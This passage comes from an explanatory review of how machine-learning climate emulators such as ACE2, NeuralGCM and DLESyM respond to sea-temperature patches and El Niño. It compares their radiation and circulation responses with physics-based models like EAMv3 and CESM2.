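Van Loon and colleagues then multiplied each location's sensitivity by its observed temperature change and summed the results to estimate how radiation had changed since 1870. A warming planet should lose more energy to space, but the estimate from ACE2 showed no such trend. This may be partly because the method assumes that the effects of separate patches add up. The estimate also depended strongly on whether the patches were warm or cold, and became more realistic when the researchers used only patches 4 K warmer than normal.

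Nobody knows the true effect of each patch, so it is hard to tell how much of the error came from the emulator. To address this, Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions*, trained ACE2 on 51 years of output from EAMv3, a physics-based atmosphere model, and then ran the same patch experiments in both models. EAMv3's results gave them a correct answer for every patch, apart from noise from year-to-year variation.

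For three of the patches, they ran both models for 40 years and mapped the change in radiation at every location. These maps are difference images averaged over time, and the ACE2 emulator matched EAMv3 well overall. The largest errors occurred when they warmed the western Pacific near the equator. ACE2 responded to that patch, but its errors reached 10 watts per square metre over southern Eurasia and the Sahara, thousands of kilometres away.

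The global averages were harder to reproduce because increases in some regions nearly cancelled decreases in others. Each of the three patches changed the global average by less than 0.5 watts per square metre. For the western Pacific patch, the emulator's error was −0.4, which is almost 0.5 in size. The run without a patch had an error of 1.8, but most of this cancelled in the subtraction.

Wu and colleagues calculated how large an effect had to be to stand out from ordinary variation. The global average varies by about 0.2 watts per square metre from year to year. A patch in the open tropical ocean raises the average temperature of the ice-free ocean by only 0.016 K. With ten years for the patch run and 20 for the comparison run, the uncertainty per degree of average warming is

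0.2 × √(1/10 + 1/20) / 0.016 ≈ 5 watts per square metre

Comparing a warm patch with a cold one reduces this to about 3, because the temperature difference doubles. Even so, the effects of many patches outside the tropics were too small to detect, so a blank there doesn't show that those patches have no effect.

Across all the patches, the emulator's map of sensitivities had a correlation of 0.53 with EAMv3's. Both maps contain noise, so even a perfect emulator would score below 1. But the differences for many tropical patches were too large to be due to noise, especially in the eastern Pacific north of the equator. The researchers suspect that 51 years of training data contain too few patterns of sea temperature. The emulator reproduced the historical trend in radiation, but the researchers don't recommend it as a substitute for the physics-based model in this kind of experiment.

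These experiments can't show how a patch's influence travelled. ACE uses spherical Fourier layers, which reach the whole globe in one pass, and Van Loon and colleagues saved only monthly averages. It might have spread through realistic weather, or the network might have responded everywhere in the first six hours. Saving the first few days of output at every step would show which happened.

### El Niño in NeuralGCM and DLESyM

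El Niño warms the tropical Pacific and changes the weather over much of the world, so it is a natural test of teleconnections. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) gave NeuralGCM the observed sea temperatures for 1979 to 2014 and compared strong El Niño winters with strong La Niña winters, when the tropical Pacific is unusually cold. The model reproduced the main distant patterns but overestimated the response and misplaced parts of the wave train.

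This is weaker evidence of a learned distant dependence than it might seem. The researchers supplied sea temperatures for every ocean, so an effect over the North Atlantic could have come from the local sea temperatures. NeuralGCM's physical solver can also carry waves across the globe without the neural networks.

A pacemaker experiment deals with the problem of the other oceans by making sea temperatures follow the observations in one region and letting the model calculate them everywhere else. Hua, Karamperidou and Meng (2025), in *Extratropical Atmospheric Circulation Response to ENSO in Deep Learning Pacific Pacemaker Experiments*, did this with DLESyM, an emulator that couples an atmosphere to an ocean. When DLESyM runs freely, its El Niño events are too weak to show clearly whether it has learned their distant effects.

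They controlled the tropical Pacific from 10°S to 10°N, with the control fading out by 20° on either side, and ran the emulator ten times over the years 1900 to 2009. They averaged the 500 hPa height over 200 El Niño winters and subtracted the average over 170 La Niña winters. This is equivalent to a masking test that compares two realistic fills for the same patch, with a tapered edge. They compared the result with ten matching runs of CESM2.

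The emulator reproduced the distant pattern, with low pressure over the North Pacific and high pressure over Canada and the Arctic. But its response was too strong, with the low about 50 metres deeper and the high about 50 metres higher than in CESM2. Random weather was unlikely to be the cause, because the emulator's natural variability was close to that of the observations.

Two further experiments helped locate the error. When the researchers prescribed observed sea temperatures everywhere, the response was still too strong, so the error probably lies in the atmosphere network rather than in how the emulator handles the other oceans. When they kept the El Niño signal but changed the average sea temperatures underneath it, the depth of the low over the western Pacific changed. The same patch can therefore have different distant effects in different background climates.

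According to *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026), the emulator's atmosphere is a convolutional network that advances six hours per step. A 90-day winter takes 360 steps, so a signal from the tropics has plenty of time to reach Canada in stages. The North Atlantic emulator is also convolutional, but it has only one pass to carry any influence.

The excessive response also affected extreme weather. Hua and colleagues looked at blocking, in which an area of high pressure stays in place for days and diverts the usual winds. In La Niña winters, the emulator produced far too much blocking over the North Pacific, mostly because too many events lasted ten days or more. Its strongest blocking events were still 30 to 40 metres too weak, even though its average response was too large.
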